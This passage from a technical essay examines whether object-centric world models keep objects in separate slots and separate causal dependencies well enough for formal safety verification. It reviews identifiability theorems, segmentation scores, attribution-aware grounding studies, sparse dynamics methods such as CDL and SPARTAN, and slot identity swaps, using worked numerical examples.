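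Complete occlusion violates a more basic assumption, that the image determines the scene. If B is entirely behind A, moving B by a centimetre leaves the image unchanged, so no encoder can recover B's position from it. Earlier frames can help preserve B's identity. In examples from *iSEE* (2026), a video model's slot covered no pixels while its object was hidden and returned to the same object when it reappeared. In a street scene, a comparison model's slot moved from a hidden car to the cyclist in front of it. But knowing which object has reappeared doesn't tell us where it was while it was hidden.

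A shadow on a plain, fixed table causes no difficulty, because it moves with the disc and can count as part of it. If B's shadow falls on A, the pixel depends on both, because its brightness is A's brightness multiplied by the fraction of light that B lets through. Second-order interaction allows some products, but they are too simple to describe a shadow's edge sliding across a patterned disc. Lachapelle and colleagues note, however, that taking logarithms turns products into sums. If A's brightness is 0.8 and the shadow halves it, then log 0.4 = log 0.8 + log 0.5. A model trained on the logarithm of brightness might therefore satisfy additivity despite shadows, as long as no pixel is completely black.

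Changes in lighting affect every object at once. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) derives the consequences of a guarantee that allows such shared causes. Suppose one group of pixels depends on disc A and a lamp, and another on disc B and the same lamp. Under this guarantee, the true variables of each disc and of the lamp are not functions of the variables recovered for either of the other two, so the model represents all three separately.

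Reflections violate compositionality for the same reason that shadows on objects do. They were also the motivating example for interaction asymmetry, but the theorem covers only reflections that can be expressed with the simple products it allows. A curved surface distorts a reflection in a way that depends on the positions of both objects, and there is no reason to expect that distortion to take this form.

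Irreducibility can divide jointed bodies into objects in surprising ways. Under this definition, a robot with two two-jointed arms on a fixed base is two objects, because each arm's pixels can change in two independent ways and the pair's can change in four. If the base slides along a rail, the robot is a single object, because each arm's pixels can change in three independent ways but the pair's can change in five, not six. Treating the robot as one object may suit verification, since the sliding base links the arms. But Brady and colleagues' 2023 theorem also assumes that all objects have descriptions of the same length, and a scene containing a robot described by five numbers and a disc described by two doesn't meet that condition.

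Identical discs violate the assumption that the image determines the scene even when they don't touch, because swapping them changes the description but not the image. The theorems therefore don't cover the discs for which counting could save a verifier the most work. A weaker theorem might be enough for counting, but it would have to treat the two swapped descriptions as the same scene.

If a model reconstructs pretrained features instead of pixels, the theorems have to apply to the features, and each feature has to depend on a single object. This is doubtful for vision transformers such as DINOv2, where the features of each patch can depend on the whole image.

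### From an exact theorem to a trained network

The theorems require the reconstruction error to be exactly zero over the whole training distribution, which in practice means infinitely many images and perfect training. A real network has a small error on a finite set of images, and none of these theorems bounds how much the slots can mix for a given training error.

Suppose a network stores the positions of two discs, x₁ and x₂, as x₁ + 0.01x₂ and x₂. A pixel that changes at rate g as disc 1 moves then adds only 0.01g² to the contrast, compared with 0.25g² for the sum-and-difference code. Even so, on a table 100 cm long, treating the first variable as disc 1's position could give an error of up to 1 cm, and with nonlinear motion the variable still has two parents. The exact theorem doesn't apply here, and it can't be used to work out how much error a verifier should allow for.

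Slot identifiability also leaves the function hₖ unknown. A slot may contain everything about disc A's position and nothing else, but a rule that A must stay 5 cm from the edge is in centimetres, so someone has to measure the disc in known positions and match those positions to slot contents. Since hₖ can be any smooth invertible function, it could bend sharply between two measured positions, and a proof would need a limit on how sharply.

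*LinSlot* (2026) narrows this gap by modelling a slot's content as a sum of contributions from separate properties plus Gaussian noise. If each property follows a mixture of Gaussian distributions and the contributions are piecewise linear, the properties are identifiable up to their order, scale and offset. One entry might then equal a·x + b, where x is the disc's position along the table and a and b are unknown. Once someone had established which entry describes x, two measured positions would be enough to find a and b. However, the assumptions must again hold exactly. If a disc is equally likely to be anywhere on the table, its position doesn't follow a finite mixture of Gaussians, although such a mixture can come close.

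## Do trained models put one object in each slot?

The theorems about clean slots assume perfect training, so anyone relying on a real network has to measure how well its slots match the objects. Most researchers compare each slot's mask, the region of the image it covers, with the true outlines of the objects. They usually report two scores, the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) and the mean best overlap (mBO).

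### What the usual scores measure

FG-ARI compares pairs of pixels. If two pixels lie on the same disc, one slot should cover both, and if they lie on different discs, different slots should cover them. Background pixels don't count. The score is

FG-ARI = (S − E) / (½(P + Q) − E), where E = PQ/T.

Here T is the total number of pairs, P is the number on the same object, Q is the number in the same slot, and S is the number on the same object and in the same slot. E is the value of S expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

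Suppose each of the four discs on the table covers ten pixels. One slot covers both A and B, and two other slots cover C and D. There are 780 pairs of disc pixels, of which 180 lie on the same disc and 280 fall in the same slot, so E is 64.6. All 180 pairs that share a disc also share a slot, so the score is 115.4/165.4, or 0.70.

mBO pairs each object with the mask that fits it best, divides the area they share by the total area they cover together, and averages the result over all objects. If the best mask for a disc covers the disc's 10 pixels and 30 pixels of the table, the overlap for that disc is 10/40, or 0.25.

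| What the masks cover | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Each slot covers one disc exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each slot covers one disc and 30 pixels of the table | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| One slot covers A and B, two others cover C and D | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Two slots cover half of B each, three others cover A, C and D | 0.91 | 0.88 |

FG-ARI is perfect in the second row because it ignores the background. mBO does account for the loose outlines, but it scores them far below a slot that merges two discs. The loose outlines would probably be better for verification, since a merged slot has to represent 2,500 combinations of positions.

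In a video, slots can also swap objects. Suppose two slots cover discs A and B exactly but swap them halfway through. Each frame on its own scores 1 on both measures. But FG-ARI computed over the whole video, as if it were one large image, is about 0, because pixels on the same disc then share a slot no more often than by chance.

Neither score depends on what a slot contains. A slot whose mask fits disc A exactly may also store the position of disc B. Both scores would still be 1, even though the stored position could give disc A an extra parent.

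The choice of score can also change which model looks best. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained 250 models on five sets of synthetic images. Most were object-centric, and the rest stored the whole scene in one vector. On images of simple two-dimensional shapes, the object-centric models' rankings by adjusted Rand index and by an overlap score similar to mBO were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.03.

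Dittadi and colleagues also trained small networks to read each object's properties, such as its colour and position, from its slot. On one dataset of 3D shapes, the accuracy of these readings correlated strongly with the adjusted Rand index, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.97. The correlation was weaker elsewhere, and only 0.21 for the colours of stacked blocks. An accurate reading shows that the slot contains its own object's properties, but the slot may also contain information about neighbouring objects.

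### Unfamiliar objects and scenes

If slots are separate, an unfamiliar object should disturb only its slot. Dittadi and colleagues tested this by altering one object in each test image. Depending on the dataset, they gave an object a random colour, covered it with the texture of Hokusai's *Great Wave*, or added a triangle to scenes that had never contained one.

The models generally still separated the objects, although the new texture sometimes lowered the scores moderately. The small networks read the properties of the familiar objects about as well as before, but they often did much worse on the altered object. Retraining these networks on the altered scenes did not significantly improve the results, so the slot itself had probably lost some of the information.

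This is encouraging for verification. If someone left a mug on the table, the slots for the four discs might remain usable even if the mug's slot was not. But the result is an average accuracy on synthetic images, and that average could change little even if the mug badly distorted a disc's slot in a few scenes.

Changes to the whole image had more varied effects. Covering part of it with a grey square, or adding more objects than in training, usually lowered the segmentation scores only slightly. Cropping the image and enlarging the middle often lowered them a lot. Moving the camera closer to the table would change the image in a similar way, so a guarantee about slots might have to specify the camera's position. Property readings often got much worse under all these changes, and retraining didn't restore them to their original level.

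### Right answers from the wrong slot

Information about an object may also be stored in a slot whose mask covers something else. A verifier checking a rule about disc A would then have to include that slot, even though it seems to describe another disc. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) introduces a test for this that combines where the slots are with what they contain.

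They connected each slot encoder to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about photographs. The language model received seven slots for each image. They then tested it on 10,000 questions for which they had the outlines of the relevant objects:

1. They checked whether the answer was right. A wrong answer scored zero.
2. They measured how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the answer.
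3. They picked the K most influential slots, where K was the number of objects relevant to the question.
4. They calculated the overlap between those slots' combined masks and the objects' true outlines. This was the score for a right answer.

Suppose a question concerns discs A and B, but the two most influential slots cover A and C. If the masks of those slots share ten pixels with the true outlines of A and B, and the masks and outlines cover 30 pixels in total, a right answer scores 10/30, or about 0.33. Singh and colleagues call the average of these scores over all questions attribution-aware grounded accuracy. An older measure, grounded accuracy, also multiplies right answers by an overlap, but it doesn't account for which slots influenced the answer.

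The table gives results for four slot encoders, each paired with the larger of two language models. DINOSAURv2 is a version of DINOSAUR with newer pretrained features, and FT-DINOSAUR also adjusts those features during training. SPOT, like DINOSAUR, reconstructs pretrained features. mFRESA is Singh and colleagues' own model, which reconstructs pretrained features, edges and the image.

| Encoder | Right answers | Grounded accuracy | Grounded accuracy with influential slots only |
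|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 68.5% | 33.2% | 12.4% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 65.2% | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| SPOT | 68.3% | 41.5% | 15.1% |
| mFRESA | 71.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% |

Dividing the last column by the first gives the average overlap for right answers alone. It is 18 per cent for DINOSAURv2 and only 22 per cent even for mFRESA. So when the language model answered correctly, the most influential slots often matched the relevant objects poorly. In one example, the language model answered correctly with both SPOT and another encoder, StableLSD, but relied on the wrong slot each time. Singh and colleagues don't count such cases, so the share of right answers that came from a wrong slot is unknown.

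The low scores may exaggerate the problem, partly because some questions can be answered without the image. On the dataset the questions came from, the same language model answered 40 per cent correctly when given random noise instead of an image. In such cases, the most influential slots are weak evidence of where the encoder stores an object. The measure of influence is also rough. With the smaller language model, a different standard method of measuring influence lowered mFRESA's score from 13.9 to 9.5 per cent, although the ranking of the encoders stayed similar.

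Singh and colleagues also found that better masks didn't always make slots more useful. In a comparison of four encoders, FT-DINOSAUR had the highest mBO, 36.1 per cent, but the lowest accuracy on a widely used set of questions, 61.0 per cent. DINOSAURv2 had an mBO of 28.4 per cent and an accuracy of 63.8 per cent. FT-DINOSAUR's adjustments may improve its masks but make its features less general. Four encoders are too few to establish a trend, but they show that mBO can't replace a test of what the slots contain.

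### Cutting the objects out first

A simple way to keep neighbouring objects out of a slot is to remove them from the image before encoding it, as *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) recommends. A segmentation program first outlines each object. For each outline, the method replaces everything outside it with grey, crops the image to the object and passes the result to an ordinary image encoder, which produces one vector for that object.

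They compared two segmentation programs, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), with slot models on simulated scenes of realistic objects. Neither program had been trained on these scenes.

| Method | FG-ARI, 3 to 10 objects | mBO, 3 to 10 objects | FG-ARI, 11 to 23 objects | mBO, 11 to 23 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

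The advantage was largest in crowded scenes, where HQES's mBO was more than double FT-DINOSAUR's. Segmentation programs learn from images with marked object outlines, whereas most slot models learn to find objects without them. Rubinstein and colleagues see no need to keep training without outlines, and verification doesn't require it either.

They conclude that the field has largely achieved its goal of separating objects. That may be true for many applications, but an mBO of 70 still allows large errors. If a mask includes a strip of the neighbouring disc, some information about that disc enters the vector. Even a perfect mask can reveal something about a neighbour, because when A partly covers B, the shape of B's visible part depends on where A is.

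Rubinstein and colleagues used the separate vectors to classify photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. An ordinary classifier got 83.6 per cent of the hardest group right. Isolating the bird raised this to 92.1 per cent with FT-DINOSAUR masks and 96.0 per cent with HQES masks.

In these tests, however, Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to choose which cut-out object to classify. When the program chose without the label, accuracy with HQES was 86.8 per cent. On another set of photographs, cutting out objects without using the label lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 88.6 per cent. They therefore regard selecting the relevant object as the main remaining problem. This should be less of a problem for a verifier that tracks all the objects in a scene, because it doesn't have to pick one.

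They also tried leaving the whole image visible and giving the encoder the outline as an extra input. With HQES's masks, this reached 89.1 per cent on the bird photographs instead of 96.0 per cent. The background apparently still affected the result, which suggests that marking an object separates it less effectively than removing everything around it.

Cropping removes the object's position and size from the image, so a world model would have to store them separately, as the particle model of Daniel and colleagues does. The experiments covered only single images, so they don't show whether a segmentation program would follow the same disc through a video. Some world models already use segmentation programs. OC-STORM, for example, uses SAM to help obtain its object features.

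### Planning with well-bound and poorly bound slots

Better slots can help a robot plan, but good planning doesn't prove that the slots are good. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Push-T, the block-pushing task, and on a task where a simulated robot arm moves a cube.

Nazirjonov and colleagues started from Causal-JEPA, a world model that hides some objects' past during training. On Push-T, its slot encoder, VideoSAUR, split objects across several slots and mixed them with the background. They replaced it with SlotContrast, whose extra training loss keeps each slot on the same object from one frame to the next. On Push-T, SlotContrast gave the robot, the block and the background separate slots.

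One experiment tested whether slot quality affects planning by saving SlotContrast at several stages of its training, when its slots ranged from poor to good. Each version was used to train a separate world model, with the same dynamics module design and the same planner. Planning success correlated with slot quality, at 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO. Both scores were calculated over whole videos, so they fell when slots swapped objects partway through.

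The improvement levelled off once the slots were good. The correlation also does not fully establish the cause, because the later versions of SlotContrast had trained for longer and may have improved in other ways, such as how precisely their slots recorded positions.

With the robot arm, the improvement levelled off much earlier. The arm is large and easy to separate, so it dominates the scores, while the small cube that matters for the task contributes little. A safety check could have the same problem if its rule concerns one small object, because a high average score for the scene doesn't show that that object's slot is reliable. Task success was also a weak test with the arm, because random movements reached the goal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent on Push-T.

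Nazirjonov and colleagues then examined the effects of hiding slots and of proprioception, which here means giving the model the robot's readings of its own state as well as the images. Causal-JEPA uses both. The table shows success rates on Push-T.

| Encoder and extra input | No slots hidden | One slot hidden | Two slots hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast with proprioception | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
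| VideoSAUR | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR with proprioception | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

Without any additions, the well-bound slots reached a success rate of 84.7 per cent and the poorly bound ones 74.7 per cent, averaged over three training runs with 50 goals each. With proprioception and one hidden slot added, the poorly bound slots reached 85.3 per cent, which is one more success in 150 attempts than the well-bound slots had without additions.

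Hiding slots helped only the encoder that bound objects to slots poorly, and only when the model also received the robot's proprioceptive readings. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model used these readings as a shortcut instead of learning from the images how objects affect each other. This casts doubt on the idea that hiding an object's past teaches a model about interactions, at least on Push-T. They didn't repeat the tests with questions about colliding objects, where hiding slots had also helped.

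A success rate of 85 per cent doesn't show whether a model has separated its objects, because a planner can succeed if the slots together contain enough information about the scene, however it is divided among them. DINO-WM, which has no slots, did slightly better than Causal-JEPA when Nam and colleagues compared them on Push-T. Verification, however, requires knowing which slot contains what, because a verifier might otherwise delete a slot that still affects the object it is checking.

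Nazirjonov and colleagues also changed the scenes after training. When the colours of objects changed, the SlotContrast model had the highest success rate and DINO-WM's fell only moderately. The success rate of LeWM, which learns a single vector for the whole scene without pretrained features, collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three models on Push-T. The SlotContrast model and DINO-WM both use pretrained features, which may account for more of the robustness than the slots do.

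Every model failed when the objects had new shapes, such as an L instead of a T. A new shape changes how the block moves when the robot touches it, so the slots may have followed the block correctly while the dynamics module predicted the movement of a T. The success rate doesn't distinguish this from a failure of the slots. In either case, a proof about T-shaped blocks wouldn't cover an L-shaped one.

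### Separable objects without slots

A model may also learn to distinguish objects without slots. Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, compared C-SWM, the slot model that passes messages between objects, to a similar model that stores the whole scene in one vector. They trained both on five sets of videos and tested how well each predicted the future.

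The model without slots was competitive on all five datasets and sometimes better. In the original C-SWM experiments, by contrast, a version without separate slots did much worse. The two studies used different networks. Saanum and colleagues also found that predictions generally improved with more training data, so slots may matter most when data is limited.

They then tested whether the single vector distinguished the objects. They encoded pairs of images in which only one object changed and recorded the absolute change in each number in the vector. They used a linear classifier to identify the changed object from these values. It was right nearly 100 per cent of the time in the simplest scenes and about 70 per cent in harder ones, well above chance.

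A perfect score on this test doesn't require separate codes. Suppose a network stores the positions of two discs as

u = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and v = 0.1x₁ + x₂.

Moving disc 1 by 10 cm changes u by 10 and v by 1, while moving disc 2 by the same distance changes u by 1 and v by 10. A classifier can tell which disc moved just by checking which number changed more. But both numbers depend on both discs, so in general each has two parents. The sum-and-difference code would fail the test because moving either disc changes both numbers by the same amount.

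Saanum and colleagues found overlapping codes of this kind in their trained models. Objects became easier to distinguish with more training data, but the parts of the vector that described them never became completely separate.

Learning to predict the next state was important. When a similar model was trained only to recognize altered versions of the same image, the classifier did little better than chance. Dittadi and colleagues trained all their models on still images, which may help explain why they found that properties were usually harder to read from models without slots.

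Overlap may even help a model generalize. In the model without slots, moving a red cube and moving a blue cube in the same direction changed the vector in similar ways. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about one cube to the other. In C-SWM, changes to different objects were less alike, because each object had its own part of the state.

*COAT* proposes another test that works with or without slots. Adding the same objects to two different scenes should change the representation consistently. This can show whether a model treats an object the same way everywhere, but it doesn't test for separate parents. The sum-and-difference code also changes consistently, because moving disc 1 to the right by 10 cm always adds 10 to both numbers.

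A verifier might still be able to use an overlapping code if the code could be translated exactly into separate objects. In the example with u and v, disc 1's position is x₁ = (u − 0.1v)/0.99, so a verifier that knew the code could recover both positions. A real network may mix its objects differently in different scenes, and a classifier that can tell which object moved doesn't provide the translation. A verifier would need both the translation and a limit on its error for every state that the proof covers.

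## Do learned dynamics keep objects separate when they move and touch?

An encoder may give each disc its own slot, but the dynamics module can still mix the discs when it predicts the next step. Disc B's predicted position might depend on discs at the other end of the table, the contents of B's slot might change when nothing has touched B, or two slots might swap discs after a collision. These errors can be small enough to leave predictions accurate on average, but they would still be a problem for a verifier, which relies on a complete list of each slot's parents and on each slot describing the same disc throughout.

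### Why attention connects every slot

Attention weights in a standard transformer can be tiny but never exactly zero. If the slot for disc B assigns a score of 6 to itself and 0 to each of A, C and D, its weight on itself is 0.993 and its weight on each of the others is about 0.0025.

Even a weight this small can matter, because the model multiplies it by a vector computed from A's slot, and nothing limits the size of that vector. If one of the vector's entries changes by 100 cm as A crosses the table, B's predicted position can change by 0.25 cm. An error of that size in the same direction at every step would move B's predicted position by almost 10 cm, a whole cell, within 40 steps.

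The weights also depend on what the slots contain, so a weight that stays at 0.0025 in every test video may be much larger for an arrangement that isn't in those videos. In a transformer with several layers, C's slot may take in information about A in the first layer, and B's slot may take it from C's slot in the second. B then depends on A even if the direct weight from A to B is zero in both layers.

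*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) explains why ignoring small attention weights doesn't reliably identify an object's true parents. If only A affects B, the model needs some attention on A to predict B well, but that weight doesn't have to be the largest. A cutoff may therefore delete A and keep C and D, neither of which affects B.

Unnecessary parents can also make predictions worse. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, give the example of a room with two doors and a wall clock. A dense model, which predicts every variable from all the others, may mispredict the state of one door because the clock shows a time that never occurred in training. The researchers also moved some objects to unfamiliar positions and measured how accurately models predicted everything else. In some of the complex environments, dense models'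 accuracy fell by 60 to 90 per cent.

### One graph for all situations

Wang and colleagues propose causal dynamics learning (CDL), which tests every pair of variables for dependence. To decide whether variable i is a parent of variable j, CDL predicts j's next value twice, once from the action and all current variables and once without i. It then computes

CMIᵢⱼ = average of log [ p(s′ⱼ | a, s) / p(s′ⱼ | a, s without sᵢ) ]

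over recorded transitions. This is the conditional mutual information between i and the next value of j. If i adds nothing, both predictions are the same and the logarithm is zero. CDL makes i a parent of j if the average reaches a chosen threshold.

With exact probabilities, one such test per pair is enough to find the true graph. The proof assumes, among other things, that the state is fully observable and that the variables change independently of each other given the current state and action. Discs in contact violate the independence assumption.

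CDL's network turns each variable into a list of features and keeps only the largest value across variables at each position in the list. To leave a variable out, it sets that variable's features to minus infinity, so a variable that isn't a parent has exactly zero influence on the prediction. A verifier could read the model's parents directly from these settings, which it cannot do with attention weights. It would still need evidence that the real objects have the same parents.

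The main tests used two simulated environments, and CDL received the variables directly instead of images. In the first, ten objects changed colour according to a known graph, and CDL classified between 99.1 and 100 per cent of the possible links correctly. The second had a robot arm, a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moved at random and three moving markers. There CDL classified 90.2 per cent of the links correctly, compared with 84.4 per cent for a method that penalizes the number of links.

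At 90.2 per cent accuracy, about 54 of the 552 possible links are wrong. Accuracy can also be high when many true links are missing. If only 50 of the 552 were real, a graph with no links would score 91 per cent.

Rare interactions are the easiest to miss. Suppose A hits B in one of every 10,000 recorded steps, and in those steps knowing A's position raises the predicted probability of B's actual next cell from 0.01 to 1. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 4.6 in those steps and 0 in all others, so the average is 0.00046. With a threshold of 0.01, CDL's graph would have no edge from A to B, and a proof based on that graph would leave out every collision between them.

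To collect better data, Wang and colleagues rewarded the robot for finding situations in which the dense predictor did better than the sparse one, which suggests that the graph is missing a parent. This improved the graph's accuracy only slightly, to 90.2 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent when the robot moved at random for the same 1.8 million transitions.

Even a perfect version of CDL would help little with the discs on the table, because it learns a single graph for all situations. Any disc can hit any other at some point, so the correct graph connects every disc to every other.

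### Graphs that change with the state

Most of the time, the discs don't affect each other. Suppose they are 6 cm wide and a push moves A by at most 12 cm. A can then hit B directly only if their centres start within 18 cm of each other. This is possible for 836 of the 2,500 pairs of cells, or about a third, with 10 cm squares, and for about a quarter of pairs with 5 cm squares. For all other pairs, a verifier can ignore A when it computes B's next cell, unless a third disc lies between them and passes the push on.

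A is still a parent of B in the full graph, because the model must use A's position to determine that A is too far away to affect B. But B's table can be smaller because of what Guestrin and colleagues call context-specific structure.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses this independence to create training data. Suppose one recorded step shows A moving while B is far away, and another shows B moving while A is far away. Combining A's movement from the first with B's movement from the second gives a plausible new step. The method rejects a combination if the objects interact in either original step or in the new one. *MoCoDA* (2022) extends this by using a learned dynamics model to predict the outcome of each new combination.

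To do this, the method must know which objects are interacting at each step. Lei and colleagues describe a proposal by Pitis and colleagues to identify them by applying a cutoff to a transformer's attention weights. Lei and colleagues say this can work in simple environments where the model receives the true state, but not in more complex environments or with images.

Their own model, SPARTAN, adds a switch for every pair of slots. The switch from slot j to slot i is on with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are vectors computed from the slots' current contents and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the switch is off, slot i receives no content from slot j. To account for indirect influence, SPARTAN counts the paths through all its layers:

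Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I).

Here Aˡ is the table of switches in layer l, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and I stands for each slot's connection to itself. Slot j is a parent of slot i if there is at least one path from j to i. Training reduces the expected number of paths while keeping the average prediction error at or below that of a fully connected model.

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a modified version of the video game Pong, on a physics simulation called CREATE with balls, ladders and cannons, and on recordings of real traffic. The table shows the average number of links that must be added or removed to turn the learned graph into the reference graph.

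| Method | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Transformer with a cutoff | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | Not applicable |

The comparison gave the plain transformer an advantage, because Lei and colleagues chose its cutoff using the true graphs. SPARTAN used fewer links but predicted about as accurately as the transformer. The traffic figures are less reliable, because their reference graphs come from people's judgement of which vehicles matter. In the two simulations, the models received the true outlines of the objects, so the results don't include errors from a slot encoder.

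The traffic data also shows that distance alone can be a poor guide to which cars affect each other, since a car far ahead in the same lane may matter to a driver when a nearby car in the opposite lane does not. A distance rule is much safer for discs that affect each other only by contact.

In another test, Lei and colleagues removed objects that weren't parents of the predicted object, which should have made no difference. The plain transformer's error changed by an average of 1,140 per cent in Pong and 138 per cent in CREATE, while SPARTAN's changed far less.

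An average of 1.17 wrong links per step is a good result for prediction, but it adds up to about 175 wrong links over 150 steps. The score also counts missing and unnecessary links equally, although only missing ones threaten soundness. SPARTAN limits the average prediction error, so training may still remove a link that matters only in rare collisions. Wang and colleagues warn that methods that penalize links can lose accuracy on rare events when the penalty is strong.

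SPARTAN's switches would also need to change before a verifier could use them. They are random, and their probability of being on is never exactly zero, so any link could turn on. A developer could replace each switch with a fixed rule, such as "on if the probability is above one half". The verifier would then have to show that a switch stays off throughout a cell, since it may be off at one point in the cell and on at another.

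Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a new graph for each step. They divide each object's state into a part d that changes, such as position, and a part c that doesn't, such as mass. The changing part follows

dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a, ε) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ, δ), summing over the current neighbours j of object i,

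where a is the action, and ε and δ are noise. With no neighbours, the sum disappears and the object depends only on itself and the action. The sum also treats each neighbour's effect separately, which may be wrong when B is caught between two other discs.

The model starts from slots based on pretrained image features. It learns to reconstruct and predict these features and to predict rewards, while a separate network infers a graph of which pairs of objects are interacting. Feng and colleagues trained this network either by sampling each link during training or by using independence tests like those of CDL. In a simulated world of simple moving shapes, both approaches gave more accurate graphs than methods based on attention weights. The advantage held for new combinations of properties such as colour and shape.

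The sparse graph also improved control. On Libero, a set of simulated household and tabletop robot tasks, Feng and colleagues replaced the learned graph with one that connected every object to every other. The success rate fell from 81 to 63 per cent, and from 70 to 52 per cent on new combinations.

### Slots that change before contact

Even with the right graph, a slot may not describe its object reliably during an interaction. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in DLPWM, a particle-based world model. The paper compared DLPWM with DreamerV3 on tasks in which a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or another small object.

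DLPWM reproduced images more accurately than DreamerV3. On a measure of visible difference, where lower is better, DLPWM scored 0.038 for the cube and DreamerV3 scored 0.050. With combinations of shape and colour missing from training, DLPWM scored 0.064 and DreamerV3 scored 0.096. The two models were about equally good at predicting images 15 steps ahead.

For control, however, a policy that used DLPWM's particles soon learned to reach for the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and DreamerV3 did better overall. Ferraro and colleagues tried two networks for combining information from the particles, and the policy had the same difficulty with both.

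To find out why, they looked at the object's particle around the moment the arm touched it. The particle's position, size and appearance entries should change only once the arm starts to move the object, but they began to change up to ten frames earlier, as the arm approached. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that this disturbed the policy just when it needed precise information.

Part of the change may be harmless. A particle's appearance entries describe the area around it, so they could change when the arm enters that area, even if the encoder works as intended. This explanation is less convincing for the position and size entries, since the object hadn't moved or grown.

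The evidence is thin because the analysis covers only 39 contacts from ten episodes, and Ferraro and colleagues trained each model only twice. Contacts within an episode are probably similar, so they provide less information than 39 separate trials would. The results are also averages for one kind of task, and they don't show that the shift caused the poor control. Testing that would require removing the shift and seeing whether the policy improved.

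A sample of this size would be equally weak evidence that a model is reliable. If 39 independent contacts produced no shifts, the true shift rate could still be as high as 7.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If only the ten episodes were independent, it could be as high as 26 per cent.

If the effect is real, it matters for verification because the model's objects interact before the real ones do. If a disc approaches at 1 cm per frame, ten frames correspond to 10 cm. A verifier that treated the model's discs as independent until they touched, as the real discs are, would then be wrong.

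Ferraro and colleagues suggest giving the policy a moving average of each slot as well as its current contents, to smooth out brief disturbances. They haven't tested this yet. If each new frame counted for a tenth of the average, a shift lasting ten frames would still change the average by 65 per cent of the shift's size. The verifier would also have to include the averages in the state, doubling the number of values per slot.

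### Where object-centric models control better

Other object-centric models have done better than DreamerV3. Feng and colleagues report the following success rates for tasks that differed from those in training.

| What was new | Tasks | Feng and colleagues | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of objects | Pushing and switching | 91% | 90% |
| Properties of objects | Household tasks (iGibson) | 79% | 62% |
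| Properties of objects | Libero | 76% | 59% |
| Combinations of skills | Pushing and switching | 81% | 66% |
| Combinations of skills | Kitchen tasks | 73% | 59% |

The advantage is clear in four of the five rows, although results on iGibson and Libero varied a lot. In the first row, TD-MPC2, another model without separate objects, scored 95 per cent, better than both.

Keeping objects separate may not be the main reason for these gains. In Feng and colleagues' system, a high-level policy chooses which objects should interact and a low-level policy carries out the interaction. Removing the high-level policy lowered the success rate on Libero from 81 to 58 per cent, while replacing the sparse graph caused a smaller drop.

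Nishimoto and Matsubara tested their slot-based agent, STICA, on eight tasks with a first-person view of a scene full of objects and three tasks with a fixed camera. They report that STICA learned faster than leading agents and reached better final results. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that SOLD, another slot-based system, has shown benefits in tasks that depend on relations between objects, but they consider the evidence across different benchmarks limited.

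STICA's success doesn't show that its dynamics are sparse, because its dynamics module is a transformer that processes all the slots together. The graph that STICA estimates describes which slots matter for choosing an action or judging how good a situation is, not which objects affect each other. Nishimoto and Matsubara say they don't use "causal" in the sense of causal inference.

### When slots trade objects

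STICA's encoder returns its slots in a random order for each frame, so during training Nishimoto and Matsubara reorder them to match the model's predictions as closely as possible. Suppose the model predicts disc A at 20 cm and disc B at 30 cm, and the encoder's first slot has a disc at 31 cm and its second has one at 19 cm. Pairing them in that order gives a total difference of 22 cm, while swapping the slots gives 2 cm, so the method swaps them.

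If the matching used positions, a verifier could sometimes prove it correct. The centres of two 6 cm wide discs are always at least 6 cm apart. If the encoder measures positions exactly and every prediction is less than 3 cm off, each prediction is closer to its own disc than to any other, so the best pairing is the correct one. STICA compares the slots' learned codes instead, and two codes may be close even if the discs are far apart, so the argument would need a proven minimum distance between codes.

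How much a swap matters depends on the rule. If all discs are identical and the verifier only counts how many are in each cell, a swap changes nothing. But if A is heavier than the others, or the rule is specifically about A, a swap makes A appear to jump across the table, and a sound abstraction would have to include that jump as a possible transition. The same applies to any unnoticed swap after a collision, when two discs are close together and the model's predictions are likely to be least accurate.

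Ferraro and colleagues suspect that slots occasionally changed identity in their experiments too. Daniel and colleagues say slot-based video models are known to divide scenes into objects inconsistently and make blurry predictions. Their particle model keeps its particles in a fixed order, but a moving disc can still be represented by different particles over time.

### More objects than in training

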